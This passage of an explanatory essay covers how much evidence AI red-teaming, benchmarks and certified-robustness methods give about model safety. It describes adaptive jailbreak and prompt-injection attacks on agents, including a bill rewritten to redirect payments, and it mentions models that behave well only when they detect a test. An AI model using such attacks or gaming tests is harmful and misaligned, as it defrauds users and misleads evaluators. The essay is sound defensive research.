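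These numbers are uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/*n*. For 10,000 attempts, that means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points in the worst case, twice the estimate. The error here is probably much smaller, around 0.08 points, because so few kinds occurred only once. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that no estimator of the unseen share can be accurate in relative terms for every distribution, even with unlimited data. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) offers an estimator with far less bias than Good-Turing, but Good-Turing's bias was already tiny in a sample of this size.

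### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers face the same question when they use fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, so each tester decided from experience.

If a fuzzer has found no faults, applying Good-Turing to the faults alone gives an uninformative estimate of zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) instead counts every kind of behaviour, such as each path through the program, as an ecologist counts species. Because an undiscovered fault is one kind of unseen behaviour, the chance that the next input does something new is at least as large as the chance that it reveals a fault.

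When independent attempts produce no faults, the rule of three is usually tighter than the Good-Turing estimate. After 10,000 such attempts, it puts the fault rate below 0.03 per cent, whereas the Good-Turing estimate is 0.4 per cent if 40 behaviours were each seen once. Good-Turing also measures whether the search is still finding new behaviours.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested the estimate on four programs with real bugs and found it too high by factors of roughly 125 to 3,600. One reason is that a single unusual run can reach a thousand new pieces of code, and the usual method counts each piece separately. Counting the run only once reduced the factors to between about 40 and 350.

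Böhme limits the assurance to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. The assurance also doesn't cover faults that the tester's tools can't recognise or inputs that the fuzzer can't generate. The same limits would apply to a language model. If an automated judge labels a harmful answer harmless, the answer isn't counted, and testing with an attacker that writes only English prompts provides no estimate for attacks in cipher.

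### The evidential ceiling

Kaur asks how far one test result can change a developer's mind. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds that a model is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget. Kaur compares two possibilities, a harm rate of *p* and a harm rate half as high. A clean run of *n* prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the worse possibility by

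[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

AdvBench is a common set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean run on it multiplies the odds by 0.07 when *p* is 1 per cent, which is strong evidence, but by 0.77 when *p* is 0.1 per cent, which is hardly any evidence. The table shows how many clean prompts Kaur's analysis requires for several standards of evidence.

| Standard | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
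| Odds fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row is the rule of three again, and most public benchmarks are large enough to meet it for harms that occur 1 per cent of the time. The last row is for a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay.

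A run of 100,000 prompts with no harmful outputs cannot halve the odds that a model has a particular harm rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This threshold depends on the alternative the developer compares against, and it falls to about 0.7 in 100,000 if the alternative is a perfectly safe model. Either way, using a larger benchmark is a poor way to rule out very rare harms.

### When is a failed search evidence of safety?

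A search that adapts to the model can be far more efficient than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur describes such a search with two probabilities. *q*₁ is the chance that it succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. *q*₀ need not be zero, because an acceptable model may still fail occasionally. A failed search multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

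If *q*₁ is 90 per cent and *q*₀ is 10 per cent, one failed search divides the odds by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. If *q*₀ is 85 per cent instead, even five failed searches provide slightly less evidence than that single one. If the two probabilities are equal, a failed search provides no evidence. A search is therefore a good test only if it succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones, however high its attack success rate.

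To measure *q*₁, the developer has to run the same search on a positive control, which is a model known to be unsafe. Athalye and colleagues' check works the same way. It lets an attack change an image without limit, so a successful change must exist.

A model that recognises tests can make the control misleading. If it behaves well only because it has detected the test, the search will succeed less often against it than against the control, and the developer will overrate the result. The review of DeepMind's safety case makes the related objection that black-box tests cannot distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and chose not to act on it.

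### Why a live loop breaks these bounds

These calculations all assume one frozen defender. Suppose instead that 299 attacks arrive during training, spread evenly over ten checkpoints, and none succeeds. The rule of three then limits the average failure rate of the ten checkpoints to about 1 per cent. The last checkpoint faced only about 30 of the attacks, so its own limit is about 10 per cent. As with regret, the result supports a much weaker claim about the model the developer wants to release than about the mixture of all the models. Robustness can collapse between one checkpoint and the next, as it did in Pan's image classifiers.

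The attacker also changes as the loop runs. As a search learns, its chance of finding a given error rises, a problem that *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls adaptive bias. A thousand early attempts that find nothing may therefore be poor evidence about the next thousand. When Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on adaptive fuzzing of eight programs, one underestimated the chance of new behaviour by more than three orders of magnitude on average, and the other two overestimated it by between one and two orders. Underestimating is more dangerous because it encourages the tester to stop too soon.

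Attackers for language models benefit from learning as well. *GPT-Red* reports an experiment in which the same frozen model attacked a defender either through independent attempts or by revising its attack after each reply. With the same number of queries, revision broke the defender on more tasks, and its advantage grew with more queries. A failure rate measured on independent attempts would therefore understate the risk from an attacker who can revise.

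Reusing a test also gradually turns it into training data, even if the developer never trains on it directly. Suppose 20 checkpoints each fail 1 per cent of the time, and the developer tries the same 100 attacks on all of them. If their results are independent, at least one checkpoint will almost certainly withstand every attack by luck. The developer who picks it gets a model that is no safer than the other 19. If the 20 checkpoints were fixed in advance, the developer could correct for this selection by doubling the number of attacks a checkpoint must withstand without failing. Correcting for it is harder when each test result influences the next round of training.

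In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large this effect can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label unrelated to any of them. A simulated analyst kept the features that happened to correlate with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63 per cent on the held-out examples, although no classifier could average better than 50 per cent on new ones.

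Dwork and colleagues' remedy puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. The program reveals a noisy held-out score only when the held-out score differs clearly from the training score. This can keep a test set useful for many more rounds, but it does not help with attacks that the people who built the set never thought of.

### A test with held-out attackers

A held-out attacker is one that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. A test that avoids the problems above would work as follows:

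1. The developer freezes everything that affects the defender's answers, including its weights, instructions, filters and sampling settings.
2. Before any attack begins, the testers write down the threat model, what counts as success, and how much computation and how many queries each attacker may use.
3. They train several new attackers against the frozen defender, using different starting models, random seeds and methods. The attackers share no results.
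4. They repeat the process, with the same budget, against a positive control.
5. They report the result of every attacker, including the unsuccessful ones, at several points in its budget.
6. If the developer changes the defender in response, the new version needs new attackers, and the old ones can join the training set.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 met only part of this standard, because they included held-out tasks but no attacker trained against the finished model.

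Each attacker counts as one trial. Even an attacker that sends 10,000 prompts and learns from each reply has made only one search. Kaur warns that counting those prompts as separate trials is the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour. The prompts show how often that attacker succeeds, but the developer also needs to know how often a new attacker would find an attack that works.

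If five attackers all fail, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 45 per cent of attackers trained in the same way would succeed. If ten all fail, the limit falls to 26 per cent, and lowering it to 5 per cent requires 59 failures with no successes. If each attacker needed roughly 1,000 GPU-days, as the ninth Go attacker did, 59 would use about 59,000 GPU-days.

The positive control can make a small test more informative. If all five attackers break the control, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that *q*₁ is at least 55 per cent. If *q*₀ is 10 per cent, five failed attacks on the frozen defender then divide the odds that the defender is as weak as the control by about 32.

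An undefended model is a weak control because it is easy to break, so beating it shows little about an attacker's ability to find subtler weaknesses. A harder control would have a planted weakness of a kind that the loop never trained against, and the attackers' designers should not know what it is.

Independent attackers may be weaker than an attacker that continues from the loop. In the Go experiments, the two attackers trained without access to the intermediate defenders did far worse against a defender with plenty of search than the attacker that continued from the loop did. Testers should therefore also train the loop's best attacker further against the frozen model. They should report its result separately, as a lower bound on the worst case, because this attacker shares a history with the defender's training.

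The result should also state the attacker's computation budget. If an attacker's success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure mainly reflects where the testers stopped. A success rate that has leveled off is more reassuring, but the attacker may just be stuck, as some of the Go attackers probably were. If five attackers all fail, the result applies to new attackers trained by the same methods with the same budget, not to an attacker with a new method or ten times the computation.

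## Which guarantees do not depend on how training went?

A certificate is a proof, or a statistical bound, that a particular finished model behaves correctly on a stated set of inputs. It covers every attack within that set, including those nobody has invented, whereas even a careful test with new attackers can miss what a better attacker would find. Checking a certificate requires the finished model but no information about the training run, so the result holds whether training converged, cycled or stopped at a random moment.

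A certificate covers only the version the developer checked. Robustness can collapse between checkpoints, as it did in Pan's image classifiers, so every new version needs its own certificate. Training also affects whether a developer can certify a model, because some models that resist every known attack are too hard to check.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a method that works with any image classifier, whatever its size or training. The method makes many copies of an image, adds separate random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Colour values range from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

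Suppose "cat" wins a share *p* of the votes, where *p* is above one half, and an attacker then moves the image by a distance *d*. This is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The noisy copies now form a cloud of the same shape around a slightly different centre. If *d* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot change far. The proof makes this exact:

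1. Consider every classifier that gives "cat" a share *p* at the original image. The one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with "cat" on the near side.
2. For that classifier, only the noise along the direction of the move matters. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution falls.
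3. The move brings the cloud's centre closer to the boundary by *d*, so the share for "cat" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ).
4. That share stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Moving the input by less than *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*) therefore cannot change the answer. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9 per cent confidence, the true share is at least 89.7 per cent. Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so the certified radius is about 0.63. Changing 100 colour values by 16 levels each, out of 255, would move the image about that far.

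The developer generates the noise, so the samples are independent draws from a known distribution, unlike the attacks in a test. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise led the developer to a wrong conclusion about this image.

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the developer can be 99.9 per cent confident only that the true share is above 99.993 per cent, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images.

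In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Ordinary predictions can use far fewer votes, but the system must then abstain when the result is too close. With 100 votes, it abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot make another class win the true vote, but may bring the vote so close to a tie that the system often abstains.

### Interval bounds

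Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each input can take and works out a range for every neuron, layer by layer, without random sampling.

For example, a network with one input, *x* = 2, might have two neurons, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, *x* − 1), and answer correctly whenever the score *a* − *b* + 0.5 is positive. If the attacker can change *x* by up to 0.5, then *a* lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and *b* between 0.5 and 1.5. Using the smallest *a* and the largest *b*, the score cannot fall below 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. This is positive, so this one calculation certifies that the network answers correctly for every input in the range.

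If the attacker can change *x* by up to 1, the same calculation gives 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the check fails. Yet the network is safe, because *a* − *b* equals 1 throughout this range and the score is always 1.5. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that an attack can succeed, because the calculation can combine values that never occur together, in this case *a* at *x* = 1 and *b* at *x* = 3.

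Splitting the range solves the problem here. The lowest possible score is 0.5 both for *x* between 1 and 2 and for *x* between 2 and 3. The strongest verifiers also split hard cases into smaller ones, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Developers can make checking easier by training the network to keep its intervals narrow, but this usually makes the network less accurate.

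### Certified and measured accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model provably classifies correctly under every allowed change. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports it alongside accuracy under AutoAttack, the collection of attacks that RobustBench uses. In each pair of rows below, the two networks have the same architecture. The limit is the largest allowed change to each colour value, out of 255.

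| Images and limit | Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0 |
| | Adversarial and interval bounds | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0 |
| | Adversarial and interval bounds | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0 |
| | Adversarial and interval bounds | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

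A network's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For the second CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 8, it is between 35.84 and 36.69 per cent, so no future attack can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.85 points. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 0 to 41.99 per cent. The estimate of about 0 is based on the verifier's failure to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

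Requiring a proof of robustness lowers the accuracy that models achieve. At a limit of 8, the best certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.39 per cent, from SortNet, a specialised architecture. The best model on RobustBench scores 73.71 per cent under attack, although it is a much larger network trained on far more data.

For ℓ2 changes, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. At a radius of 2, it reports 24.8 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 19 per cent for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that diffusion-based methods still do better on ImageNet than its own, which runs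 9 to 12 times as fast.

Adversarial training can make a network easier to certify, even though it produced almost no certificates by itself. With interval bounds alone, certified accuracy was 55.99 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 2 and 19.82 per cent on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues raised these to 65.08 and 28.19 per cent by adding an adversarially trained "teacher". The new network learns to give attacked images the answers the teacher gives the originals. At a limit of 8 on CIFAR-10, the gain was only about half a percentage point.

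The combination helps because an attack underestimates the worst-case loss and an interval bound overestimates it. Most of the gain comes from including attacks, since an earlier method that combined them with interval bounds without a teacher reached 64.41 and 27.73 per cent. On TinyImageNet, reducing the weight on the interval bounds improved all three kinds of accuracy at first, but certified accuracy collapsed when the weight was reduced further.

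### Does a certificate make a system secure?

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate shows that a model's answer stays the same near an input, but the answer may be wrong, or an attacker may already have altered the input. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label would earn a certificate everywhere and be useless.

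Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so that classifier would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. But developers need the true labels to calculate certified accuracy, and they don't have them for images that arrive in use.

A certificate can still help with an image that an attacker may have altered. Suppose attackers can move an image by at most 0.5 and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.63. The original must lie within 0.5 of it, so the classifier gives both the same answer. The developer can't tell whether the image was attacked, but knows that no attack changed the answer. If the certified radius is only 0.3, an attack could have changed the answer, so the system could pass the image to a person.

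Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds when the attacker's limit is known. Their more serious objection is that real attackers may not respect that limit and could, for example, rotate the image or measure distance differently. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.63 covers every change of up to 2.9 levels per colour value, well below the usual limit of 8. Certificates can also help an attacker by showing where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to them.

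They consider the reply that incomplete protection is still better than none, and answer that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences. This is a good reason to state beside every certificate which changes it covers, but it doesn't weaken the proof for those changes.

### Certificates for language models

Certificates for language models cannot rely on a limit on colour changes, so they need another way to define the inputs they cover.

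In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three guardrail classifiers, filters that block harmful prompts, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier converts a prompt into a list of internal features, calculates a harm score from their weighted sum and blocks the prompt if the score passes a threshold. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the features of 10,000 known toxic prompts and found the lowest score in each box with an interval calculation, which is exact here because it covers only the final layer.

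All three classifiers failed with every arrangement of boxes, so each had provable failure regions. Yet the Llama classifier had labelled 98.5 per cent of 200 test prompts correctly, and the BERT classifier 90 per cent. The failures include real prompts, because some of the 10,000 scored far below the thresholds. This makes the proof less informative, because a single box around all the prompts must fail if the classifier misses even one of them, and running the classifier on the prompts would have revealed any such miss.

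Kezins and colleagues also fitted probability distributions to the toxic prompts' features. At the threshold that best balanced missed toxic prompts against blocked harmless ones, the GPT-2 classifier would catch 90 per cent of its fitted distribution, the Llama classifier 80 per cent and the BERT classifier 55 per cent. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its coverage to 100 per cent, but also increased the number of harmless test prompts it blocked from 6 to 59 out of 100. These figures apply to features that resemble those of known toxic prompts, not to other kinds of harm or to the network that produces the features. An attacker's prompts also need not follow the fitted distribution.

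*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes one prompt and bounds the probability that the response passes an automated safety check. Its program builds a tree of possible responses and always works next on the most probable unresolved one. Suppose responses with a total probability of 0.65 have passed the check and responses with a total probability of 0.15 have failed. The other 0.20 is unresolved, so the probability of passing is between 0.65 and 0.85. The bounds are valid no matter when the program stops.

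Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the model's responses to it pass at least 90 per cent of the time, and risky otherwise. They tested five models on 300 adversarial prompts meant to produce toxic text. For Qwen3-4B, 142 prompts were provably safe, 54 were risky and 104 were unresolved. For Llama-3.3-70B, one was safe and 279 were risky. Checking each prompt took about two minutes, with responses of at most 32 tokens.

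Each certificate covers one exact prompt, one set of weights, one way of sampling responses and one maximum length. Changing a word in the prompt requires a new certificate. Even a "safe" prompt may produce a toxic response 10 per cent of the time, and an attacker can send it repeatedly.

Wadhwa and colleagues drew their prompts at random from a larger collection, so they can also bound the risk across that collection. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 83 per cent of its toxicity prompts are risky for each of three models. A safety claim would need an upper bound on the share of risky prompts, and this is a lower bound.

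SmoothLLM applies the noisy vote to text by making several copies of a prompt, randomly changing some characters in each, and following the majority of the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that a jailbreak string always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the attack's success rate falls exponentially as more characters change but does not reach zero. Their certificate allows the attack to succeed with probability up to ε after *k* changes.

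Kumarappan and Mehrotra's fitted curve for the attack program GCG on Llama 2 falls below 5 per cent after six changes. In their example, SmoothLLM changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt, and on average about ten of these are in the 100-character attack string. They calculate that ten copies are typically enough to certify that the defence works at least 95 per cent of the time.

The certificate covers only attack strings that are as fragile as the assumption requires, and only attackers who do not adapt to the random changes. Cohen and colleagues measure the vote on the image they certify, but this certificate relies on an average success rate from earlier attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models. If one attack string in 20 survived every change and the others never did, the average would still be 5 per cent, but voting would not stop the string that survives.

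### Limits on what an agent may do

A developer can also limit the damage a model can cause after an attacker fools it. CaMeL, a defence for agents that use tools, uses only the user's request to determine which steps to take and how data may pass between them. Text that the agent reads later, such as an email or a web page, can supply information but cannot add steps. CaMeL also tracks where information came from, so a policy can stop the agent from sending private data to an address it found on a web page.

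This guarantee holds no matter how an attacker words the injected text or how the model was trained. But it rules out only actions that the policy forbids. A false hotel review could still mislead an agent asked to recommend a hotel.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against prompt injection. Its attacker uses a language model to rewrite an injection over six rounds and learns only whether each attempt worked. The table shows some of the results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Filters try to remove malicious text, while Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent's actions.

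| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent (restricts actions) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT (restricts actions) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Ma and colleagues argue that training a filter on the new attacks cannot stop the attacker, who "always moves last" and can run the same search against the improved filter. Restricting actions avoids this problem because the system does not need to recognise malicious text. The results support this argument, though the rates for Progent and DRIFT are not zero. They may also understate the risk, because the attacker's goal stayed fixed. Ma and colleagues suggest that a natural way around such restrictions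 is to disguise the goal as something the user might want.

One attack shows why permissions are hard to set. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the attacker has rewritten the bill to name their own account. PIGuard finds no suspicious instruction, and the agent pays. A rule that money may go only to accounts the user has named would stop this attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying a genuine bill from a new supplier.

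CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Security and usefulness conflict most when the user lets outside text determine the agent's actions, for instance by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54.2 per cent of such tasks, compared with 17.3 per cent when the user had specified everything. Progent and DRIFT often respond to such requests by allowing the agent only to read, which blocks injected payments but also any real payment on the list.
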